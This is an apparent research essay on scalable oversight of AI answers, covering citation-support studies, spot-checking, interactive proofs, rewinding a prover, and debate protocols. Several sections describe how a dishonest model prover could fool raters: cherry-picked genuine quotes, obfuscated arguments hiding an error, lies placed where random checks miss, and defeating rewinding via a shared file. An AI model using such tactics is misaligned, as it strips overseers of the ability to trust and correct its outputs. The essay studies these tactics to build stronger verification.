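A source's existence is the easiest thing to check, provided that the answer names the source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 489,283 real exchanges between users and chatbots. Of the answers that qualified for the analysis, 31.9% included some form of attribution, but only 1.33% included an explicit web address. A program can't look up a source cited only as "studies". Even a working link is weaker evidence than a matching quote. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from sources that exist but don't support the claim, and a link checker can catch only the first kind.

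A rater can read the paragraphs around a quote in a minute or two, and will notice if the author goes on to reject the quoted statement. But, as with the lease, a qualification may come many pages later. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verbatim snippets lose context they need. A language model judged whether the full source supports each snippet as it stands. In two systems that write research reports, 3.8% and 6.4% of the snippets failed this test. These systems were only trying to summarize web pages, so the rates are weak evidence about a prover that searches for a misleading sentence.

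Some of the missing context may lie outside the document. In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider answers that cite a supporting passage but omit a relationship that changes how a reader should interpret the passage, such as a manufacturer's payment for a product review. When the evidence about such a relationship is incomplete, they leave the case unresolved rather than assume the source is independent.

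Entailment suits a rater because it only requires comparing two short texts. The rater of the Mill Road answer needs to know that a drop from 20 to 12 is 40%, but doesn't need to know anything about traffic. Nakano and colleagues collected references for the same reason. They argue that it is easier to write clear instructions for judging whether sources support a claim than for judging whether the claim is true, and that raters therefore agree more often.

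A rater needs evidence beyond the quotation to judge whether the source is right. Hospital records might reveal injuries that the council missed, but then the rater has to trust the hospital. A source's reputation helps somewhat. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which 71.4% to 86.3% of the sources that AI assistants used were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another study it cites, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Neither figure measures how often the cited statements are true, since knowing that a source is credible or AI-generated doesn't establish whether its statements are true.

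### How a genuine quote can mislead

Suppose that all four links hold for Mill Road. The road stayed open, the council counted correctly, and injuries there fell by 40%. But the report covers ten roads with new limits. On the other nine, injuries rose from 130 to 139, so the total rose from 150 to 151.

The resident asked about the town and will probably conclude that lower limits made it safer, but the report doesn't show that. This conclusion isn't in the model's answer, so a rater who checks only the stated claim has no reason to reject the answer. Reading the paragraphs around the quote may not help either if the table of all ten roads is in an appendix.

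Such a quote isn't hard to find, even if the limits have no effect. If each road has a one-in-ten chance of a fall this large by luck, at least one of ten roads will show such a fall about 65% of the time. The rater's best defence is to ask instead for the total for all ten roads, which is an equally short certificate.

Readers can seldom get a complete count of the scientific studies on a question. Menick and colleagues describe an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their own training procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, whether or not those references reflect the evidence fairly. Both teams suggest training a second model to look for opposing evidence, which a later section discusses.

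### How often citations support the claim

GopherCite attached one quote to one claim. Current systems usually link to whole pages, so the rater first has to find the relevant passage. Four studies from 2026 measured how often the cited page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (*Cited but Not Verified*) and Hirsch and colleagues tested deep research systems, which search the web many times and write a long report. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*) and Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*) tested the AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Language models or trained classifiers did most of the judging in all four studies.

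| Study | Material | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 leading commercial models | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Reports by three open-source systems on 20 questions | 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims from Google summaries of trending searches | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements from Google summaries on health | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

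The percentages don't all have the same denominator. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing research systems, gives the example of an answer with seven citations, four of them accurate. Its citation accuracy is 4/7, but its thoroughness is 4/10 because the sources would have justified ten accurate citations. Hirsch and colleagues measure *citation recall*, the share of claims needing a citation that have a supporting one, so a true claim with no citation counts as a failure. Agnoli and colleagues exclude uncited statements from their rate and report them separately, as 20.8% of all statements in the summaries.

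In a study by Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, at least 94% of the commercial models' links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. A reader who checks only whether a page is real and relevant will therefore usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't support the claim. As the limit on actions such as searches rose from 2 to 150, the rate of support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The method may be somewhat harsh, because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it.

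Hirsch and colleagues traced where the errors began. In the systems they studied, several models split the work, and each relies on notes written by the one before it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three systems, 70.8% of the sentences sampled from these notes had an error in content or citation, compared with 3.8% of the verbatim snippets. Replacing the notes with snippets raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on a set of 50 questions, but the standard errors were about four points. The weakest system, TrajectoryKit, often cited real pages for statistics it had invented.

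The two studies of Google's summaries reached very different results. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and that the text they could retrieve didn't address another 7.0%. Agnoli and colleagues found far less support. They suggest this is because their health questions were more complex than the trending searches and their classifier was strict. The classifier disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of those cases the humans had found support. Correcting for this gives the estimate of 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

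Agnoli and colleagues also compared the summaries with lists of points that physicians had written for each question. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate (the correlation was 0.01), and those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because the model writes an answer from memory and then looks for pages to cite. But 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost were for missing content rather than false statements, so the result is only limited evidence about truth. A summary can leave out a warning even if its sources support every sentence.

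### Evidence that is quicker to check

Hirsch and colleagues also had graduate students check 50 sentences by hand, and each check took about ten minutes. The students had to classify the error as well as find it, so an ordinary citation check should be faster. Still, a rater with ten minutes can't check many sentences of a long report if the evidence is scattered over several pages.

One remedy is to put the most useful sentences first. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) gives an example in which one sentence identifies *Telos* as an album by the band Forevermore, and another gives Indianapolis as the band's origin. A reader needs both to check a claim that connects the album with the city, but can skip a third sentence that repeats the first. In the paper's controlled study, people with ranked sentences read less and judged claims more accurately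 than people with an ordinary selection of evidence.

The results for highlighting are less reassuring. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the key facts in a question and marked them again where the answer used them. With the marks shown in colour, people took an average of 47 seconds to check an answer instead of 62. The highlights helped people recognize correct answers but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

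As certificates, the highlights improved completeness but weakened soundness. A coloured number shows only that the answer took the number from the question, but people may have taken the colour as a sign that the answer used it correctly. The share of right answers in a test then determines whether highlighting seems to help. If most answers are right, overall accuracy can rise even though people catch fewer errors, so Nguyen and colleagues were right to report the two effects separately.

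## Spot-checking a long argument

A rater who checks only part of a long argument may miss an error, and one wrong step can be enough to make the conclusion false. Suppose a model supports its answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, and the rater can check each step in a minute. Checking them all would take nearly seventeen hours. If one step is wrong and the rater checks 100 steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 950 checks.

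Spot checks do better when errors are common. If a fraction ε of the steps is wrong, a randomly picked step is right with probability 1 − ε. With k independent picks, these probabilities multiply:

P(all k checks miss) = (1 − ε)^k

To keep the chance of missing at or below δ, k must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε). If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, this is 298.1, so the rater needs 299 checks. When ε is small, a 5% chance of missing requires about 3/ε checks.

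| Share of steps that are wrong | Checks for a 5% chance of missing | Checks for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 39 |
| 10% | 29 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |

The formula doesn't depend on the argument's length, so 299 checks are enough for ten thousand steps or ten million. For short arguments, the formula overestimates the number of checks needed because it allows the rater to pick the same step twice. If 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, checking about 258 different steps is enough.

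Soundness covers the worst case, in which a prover defends a false conclusion with as few wrong steps as possible. In a chain where each step relies on the one before, one wrong step is enough. A rater who checks 100 of 1,000 steps at random then has a 90% chance of missing it, which is the soundness error. The prover must also commit to all the steps before the rater picks any, because a model that writes out each step on request could keep the error out of the steps the rater asks for.

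### Testing every part at once

The verifier can test all the parts of some calculations together. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a test for multiplying *matrices*, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

Suppose two schools, North and South, are comparing two shops, Hill's and Wood's. North needs 1 box of pens and 2 of paper, and South needs 3 of pens and 4 of paper. Hill's charges £5 for a box of pens and £7 for a box of paper, and Wood's charges £6 and £8. Multiplying the table of orders by the table of prices gives four bills. North would pay £19 at Hill's or £22 at Wood's, and South would pay £43 or £50. A model reports the last bill as £51 instead of £50.

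The verifier tosses a coin for each shop to decide whether to include it. It then adds up the included shops' prices for each item, works out what each school would pay at the combined prices, and compares this with the sum of the model's bills. With both shops included, pens cost £11 and paper £15, so South should pay 3 × £11 + 4 × £15 = £93, but the model's bills for South add up to £94.

| Shops included | Recalculated (North, South) | Model's bills (North, South) | Error found? |
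|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| Hill's | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | No |
| Wood's | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Yes |
| Both | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Yes |

If a table contains an error, each round finds one at least half the time, regardless of the table's size. Once the coins for all the other shops have landed, including a shop with a wrong bill changes the discrepancy in that school's total by the size of the error, so the discrepancy can't be zero both with and without that shop. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of missing every error to less than one in a million, whatever errors the model made, provided that it reported the bills before the coin tosses.

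With 1,000 schools, 1,000 products and 1,000 shops, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test take 20 million, plus some additions. With the same number of multiplications, a verifier could recalculate 20,000 of the million bills, but if one bill were wrong, the verifier would have a 2% chance of finding it.

### Rewriting the proof

Freivalds' test works because the bills are sums. The *PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem*, which Arora, Safra and others proved in the early 1990s, achieves something similar for every claim in NP, the class of claims whose certificates a computer can check quickly. A prover can rewrite any such certificate in a longer form that a verifier can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts the rewritten certificate of a true claim, and it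 accepts a string offered for a false claim at most half the time. Repeating the test lowers that rate.

The rewriting relies on an *error-correcting code*, which turns a message into a longer string so that any two different messages produce strings that differ in many places. One simple code takes every possible selection of the message's bits and records whether the number of 1s in it is odd (1) or even (0). For a message of three bits, a, b and c, there are eight selections:

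| Message | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The messages differ only in their last bit, but their encodings differ in four of the eight places.

A dishonest prover could write a string that doesn't encode any message. To guard against this, the verifier picks two selections at random and checks that their entries add up to the entry for the two combined. For instance, the entries for "a, b" and "b, c" must add up to the entry for "a, c", because b cancels out. A string that usually passes must be close to the encoding of one particular proof.

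The verifier then picks a random selection of steps from that proof and calculates, from a few entries, whether an odd number of them are invalid. For this, the encoding also has to cover products of pairs of bits. If even one step in the proof is invalid, the number will be odd half the time, for the same reason that the coin tosses exposed the wrong bill. This code would turn 200 bits into 2^200 entries, so practical systems use much shorter codes, usually based on polynomials.

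Nobody knows how to rewrite ordinary prose in this way. The verifier can add up the violations in many steps at once only if each step follows a fixed rule about bits. A step such as "the tenant gave reasonable notice" follows no such rule, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it holds. The steps of a Lean proof do follow fixed rules, but Lean's kernel can usually check all of them, so there is usually no need to spot-check.

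### Questioning a single prover

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the prover random questions, and each question can depend on earlier answers. This lets a verifier check some claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that a list of guests can't be split among three dining rooms without putting two who quarrel in the same room. Adi Shamir proved that a verifier working in polynomial time can check any claim that a computer could decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that would take.

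In a small example, two conditions, x and y, can each be false (0) or true (1), and the prover has to count how many of the four cases make at least one of them true. The right answer is 3, but the prover claims 2. The verifier replaces "x or y" with the formula x + y − xy, which equals 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 if neither is, but also has a value for other numbers, such as 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers start again from 0 after 100.

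1. The verifier asks for the count as a formula in x, with both values of y already added in. The correct formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 2, so it gives a false formula, 2x.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 14 where the correct one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend 14.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y with x set to 7. The correct one is 7 − 6y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The prover needs 14, so it gives the constant 7.
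4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 5, and works out 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The prover's formula gives 7, so the verifier rejects the claim.

A dishonest prover gets through a round undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false formula and the correct one agree. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round. With 200 conditions there would be 2^200 cases to count, but the verifier would need only 200 rounds and one evaluation of the formula at the end. A larger modulus would keep the total chance that the prover goes undetected small.

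### When the steps need human judgment

In the last step, the verifier had to evaluate "x or y" with x at 7 and y at 5. Suppose the computation instead depends on a person's judgment of whether a contract is fair, where x and y each indicate whether the contract includes one of two disputed clauses. The person can judge the contract with or without each clause, but there is no contract in which x is 7 and y is 5. The person is an oracle, which gives answers but no formula, so the verifier can't complete the last step.

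A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold no matter which oracle the prover and the verifier can consult. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement seems too strict as a general rule, since models also produce calculations and formal proofs whose rules are fully known, but it does apply to most of what raters judge.

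No protocol can solve the problem for every computation. Suppose a computation asks an oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the prover claims that the number of yes answers is even. The verifier has time to ask the oracle only 100 of those questions, but it can ask the prover any number of questions. Assume that an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim.

Since the verifier asks at most 100 of the 1,000 questions, some question has at most a 10% chance of being asked. A second oracle that differs from the first only in its answer to that question gives an odd number of yeses, so the claim is false. But a cheating prover can send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send with the first oracle. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking that question, so it accepts the false claim at least 90% of the time.

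This argument works because the other 999 answers reveal nothing about the remaining one. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove a general result for a *random oracle*, whose answers are like independent coin tosses. For some computations, the number of oracle queries the verifier needs grows in proportion to the computation's running time. The verifier can then do little better than work everything out itself. This holds even if the verifier only has to withstand provers with limited time and queries.

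### Results that survive some wrong answers

Changing a single answer can reverse the even-or-odd claim. Chen and colleagues consider computations that are *ε-robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the question is whether more than half of the 1,000 answers are yes, and 650 are. To claim the opposite, a prover has to misreport at least 150 answers, or 15% of them, and 19 random checks will find at least one misreported answer with 95% probability.

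In outline, the verification has three steps:

1. The prover fixes a list of all the questions in the computation and the oracle's answers to them.
2. The prover shows that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right. This no longer involves the oracle, so the classical methods work.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, puts those questions to the oracle, and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the list.

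If the result is false and the prover still passes the second step, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The number of samples therefore needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε. With 1/ε samples, the chance of missing every wrong answer is about 37%, and with 3/ε it is about 5%. Sampling can catch even a single error in the logic, because the encoding in the second step spreads the error over many answers.

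Verification is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier must also check that the prover listed the right questions. If the questions come in d levels, Chen and colleagues' protocol needs about d/ε oracle queries. In another version of their protocol, the prover commits to its list with a cryptographic code. This version needs only about 1/ε queries, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

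Chen and colleagues describe another solution for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. Such an oracle has a value at 7 and 5, and the verifier needs only one query. The owner of a database can convert it into this form, but nobody can convert a person's judgment this way.

### Rewinding the prover

The list in the first step may have millions of entries, too many for the verifier to read in the time it has. If the verifier instead asks the model for only the entries it wants, the model can adapt later answers to earlier requests. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a verifier that controls the computer running the model. Once the model has fixed its list, the verifier saves the model's state, asks for one entry, and restores the saved state before asking for the next. The model has no memory of the other requests, so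 its replies are the same as if it had written out the whole list beforehand.

This guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, such as a shared file. The method needs no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage partly because recent AI-discovered results, still under review, would undermine some standard assumptions about which problems are hard if correct. Rewinding also made the prover about twice as fast as the prover in a leading cryptographic system on the same task.

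Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six of its pixels and is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation takes many random views of one image and determines whether more than half of the guesses are a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26).

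The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, which hardly changed with the number of views. The chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. The query count follows from the miss-probability formula, (1 − ε)^k, where ε is the robustness and k is the number of checks. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, and the experiment required a miss probability of at most 2^−41, which takes 77 checks if ε is 0.31. At one minute per query, a person would need little more than an hour for 76 queries and about 128 years for 67 million.

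The savings in computer time were smaller. The researchers had stored the classifier's answers in advance, so the direct calculation was very fast, and the verifier was faster only above about seven million views. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the direct calculation, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs as intended, but this task didn't need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. The researchers also selected 50 images whose results were fairly robust with 256 views, so the experiment provides little evidence of how common robustness is.

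The protocol is also difficult to apply to human judgment. It lets the honest prover consult the oracle as often as it needs, but a model can't ask a person millions of questions and would have to predict most of the answers. If it predicted 2% of them wrongly, a robust computation would still give the right result. But a verifier that made 76 checks and rejected the claim at the first mismatch would reject it nearly 80% of the time.

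### Which judgments are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right isn't very meaningful, they argue. This is a good reason to prefer robust procedures, but it doesn't make the underlying questions robust. In their own example, every passage of a long legal contract must be correct. If one passage in 200 is wrong, changing the answer about that passage changes the verdict on the whole contract. A single clause in a lease can likewise take away a tenant's right to leave. Guan and colleagues give the example of working out which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of records, where a single email could settle the question.

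Chen and colleagues also suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose 15 people judge each of the 1,000 steps in an argument. The prover can reverse the verdict on one step by misreporting eight of the 15,000 judgments, or about 0.05%. With one judge per step, it would have to misreport 0.1%. The extra judges therefore make a random check less likely to find a lie. Redundancy helps here only if it makes one wrong step show up in many places, as an error-correcting code does.

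Sequences of decisions also tend to be fragile. If an argument starts by deciding which country's law governs a contract, a mistake there can lead to a false conclusion even if every later step applies the chosen law correctly.

Counts and averages with wide margins are better candidates for spot-checking. The claim that most of a product's reviews are favourable has no short certificate, but a rater can spot-check it. The rater usually won't know the true margin, but can ask the prover to label every review and use the margin in the labels. If the prover labels 80% as favourable when no more than half are, at least 30% of the labels must be wrong, and nine checks will find a wrong one with 95% probability. If the prover labels only 52% as favourable, as few as 2% of the labels may be wrong, and the rater needs 149 checks for the same probability.

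If a judgment isn't robust, the rater can settle for a weaker claim, such as that at most 1% of the passages in a contract are wrong. Auditors do something similar, as a later section explains. A second model can also look for the error and point to it, an approach known as debate. Debate can need its own stability assumption. For example, the protocol in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* works only if small variations in the input probabilities don't affect the computation much.

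The oracle could also sign its answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that digital signatures make efficient verification possible without robustness or a second model, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In their examples, a physician signs each medical judgment and a laboratory signs each test result. The prover can't forge a signature, so the verifier can confirm that the answers are real without asking the questions again. This can save the rater's time, but the verifier has to trust the signer, and the signer still has to answer every question in the computation.

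## Using a second model to point to the error

A rater with ten minutes and a forty-page lease can confirm that the lease contains a clause a model quotes as granting a right, but not that no other clause takes that right away. A second model can help if it has also processed the lease and is rewarded for proving the first one wrong. If page 31 contains such a clause, the second model can cite it, and the rater can read it in a minute. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who acts as the verifier, and training rewards the model that the judge picks.

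An opponent also helps when a model claims that an even number of an oracle's 1,000 answers are yes and the verifier can ask the oracle only 100 questions. The verifier can't check this claim by questioning a single prover. In a debate, one model lists all 1,000 answers, and its opponent points to one that is wrong. A program counts the yeses on the list, and the verifier asks the oracle only the disputed question. This works even if the oracle is a person, as long as the opponent can find the wrong answer.

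### What debate can decide in principle

With a single model, the formula is "there is an x that the judge accepts". Adding an opponent's reply, y, changes it to "there is an x that the judge accepts for every y". The claim that no other hall in town is cheaper on 14 May has this second form. The claim has no short certificate, but a debate about it can be short because the opponent only has to name one cheaper hall to refute it.

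Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge working in polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir's interactive proofs cover the same class with one prover, but they rely on algebra that can't be applied to human judgment.

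Counting primes shows how a debate narrows a large claim to a small one. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many lie between 1 and 512 and how many between 513 and 1,024. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of her numbers is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. She then splits that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds only one number is left, and Alice may have to claim that 1,003 is prime. The judge divides it by 17 and gets 59. Doubling the range would add only one round.

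The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the right count for every range, which is easy up to 1,024 but infeasible for all primes of up to 200 digits. Whether debate works with real models depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question for each setting.

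### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that the judge must inspect, in the input and the debaters' messages, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. They prove that log2(s) + 3 bits are enough for a computation with s gates. A *gate* is a single logical step that combines two bits into one, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. For 2^20 gates (about a million), the bound is 23 bits.

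The proof uses a method that they call *cross-examination*. Alice claims that the final output is 0, and Bob claims that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from the values of its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final output, he can point to that instead.
3. The verifier reads the gate's number, which takes log2(s) bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs, which take three more. If Bob is right about the gate, he wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

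If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1 and Alice writes 0, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct steps from the correct inputs would lead to 1. For example, (a AND b) AND (c OR d) should output 1 when c is 0 and the other three inputs are 1. Alice can make the last step look right by writing 0 for "c OR d", since 1 AND 0 is 0. But c OR d should be 1, so Bob points to that gate.

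The verifier can't do much better than this. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two positions next, so with k reads it can reach fewer than 2^k positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the verifier must be able to reach every one of them, which takes at least log2(n) reads. Choosing the positions at random saves at most a few reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to every problem in PSPACE by having Alice write out the judge's computation and Bob point to a wrong step in it. The number of bits the judge queries then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is, but that figure is the lower bound. If the judge's computation has as many gates as the square of the input's length, their formula gives 43.

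The model also assumes all-powerful debaters. Bob can check a million gates without that much power by recomputing them one at a time, but he may need it for a PSPACE problem whose computation is too long for anyone to write out. The paper leaves open what happens when debaters have limited computing power.

The bound also doesn't measure how much time a person needs. A lawyer might need an hour to work out whether a tenant gave reasonable notice, even though the answer is a single bit.

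### When neither model can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that arose when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

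The simplest example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Quick tests show that the number is composite without revealing its factors. The paper describes how one debater, Alice, could argue that a number like this is prime. She divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find out which. If he guesses, she divides that range into ten more. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor, and the judge decides for Alice.

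Bob can object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could make the same objection to a long and correct argument. In either case, almost every step the judge looks at is right. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would be a problem in practice, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one means little. But they believe that, for all the physics questions they studied, people can build obfuscated arguments that are harder to recognize.

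In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this many times. A debater with a wrong answer is soon relying on several false subclaims without knowing which ones they are.

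In a debate, the opponent has to find the error for the judge to check. If the opponent points to a sound step instead, the check passes and the false claim survives. The soundness of a debate therefore depends on how good the opponent is at finding errors, which the judge may have no way of knowing. A certificate doesn't need an opponent, because the check itself exposes the flaw. If a prover offers 83 and 91 as factors of 8,051, the rater can multiply them, get 7,553 and reject the pair without knowing beforehand what is wrong with it.

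Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if a random search could find a flaw in it, either because the argument is short enough or because a wrong conclusion would require many flaws. With enough time, a rater could spot-check such an argument without an opponent. Debate still helps, because a model can search a much longer argument than a person can.

### Writing out every step

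*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob predicts what a person would say about each step and names one where Alice's answer differs from his prediction. Finding an error then takes about as much computing as producing the argument. The honest debater can win with that much computing even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, one judgment would be enough.

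People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in thousands of such estimates could add up, so the protocol also needs the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if the probabilities of the human answers change by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the paper's formula gives nearly 20 million judgments of the disputed step, although a Lean version of the proof uses different constants.

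The 2023 protocol uses "cross-examination" in an older sense, from Barnes and Christiano. They wanted to stop debaters from making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. Their solution is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no information about what came later. Rewinding a single prover similarly prevents it from adapting its answers.

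Writing everything out can take a lot of work. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't judge directly. Suppose its argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full version has a million. If Alice explained only the step that Bob disputed, she would have to write only 2,000. But Bob would first have to find the wrong step among 1,000 that he might be unable to judge, so Alice could obfuscate again.

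### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can judge. In the last round, Alice's reward is

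a × (answer − p)

where p is Bob's estimate, and the answer is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds the rewards are smaller, and they depend on whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his previous one.

In the earlier example of the number with unknown factors, Alice claims that each of ten ranges contains no factor, and Bob gives each claim a probability of 90%. Neither can tell which claim is false, so Alice will probably choose a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She gains very little because she now has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates, and she can't find the flaw any better than he can.

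Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her from gaining much from false answers and needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. Their construction of Bob also requires the correct answers, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to train one. The guarantee is an average over many questions. It rewards Alice for learning to answer correctly, but unlike a certificate, it doesn't limit the chance that the judge accepts a particular false claim.

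An honest Alice can also lose if many small doubts about her subclaims add up to a large doubt about her conclusion, because Bob can then undermine a correct argument without making any single error big enough for her to exploit. The protocol therefore requires *stability*. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probabilities of its subclaims by less than ε changes the probability of its conclusion by less than ρε. The main theorem sets ρ to 1/2, so if ε is two percentage points, the conclusion's probability must change by less than one point.

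A conclusion that depends on twenty steps all being true is far from stable. If the probability of each step falls from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 82%. A conclusion that needs only two out of three pieces of evidence is much more stable. If each piece independently has a 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 99.97% chance.

Only completeness depends on stability. Without stability, the protocol may fail to reward a correct argument, but Bob can still win on average against false ones. The risk of rewarding a false argument returns if Alice makes an argument stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each step and taking a majority vote, because the pieces have to be independent and the protocol can't check that they are. Three news articles that repeat the same press release would look like three pieces of evidence but could all be wrong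 together.

### Debates in front of real judges

In the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed. They took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that had no other input. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the debaters can't lie about what they reveal.

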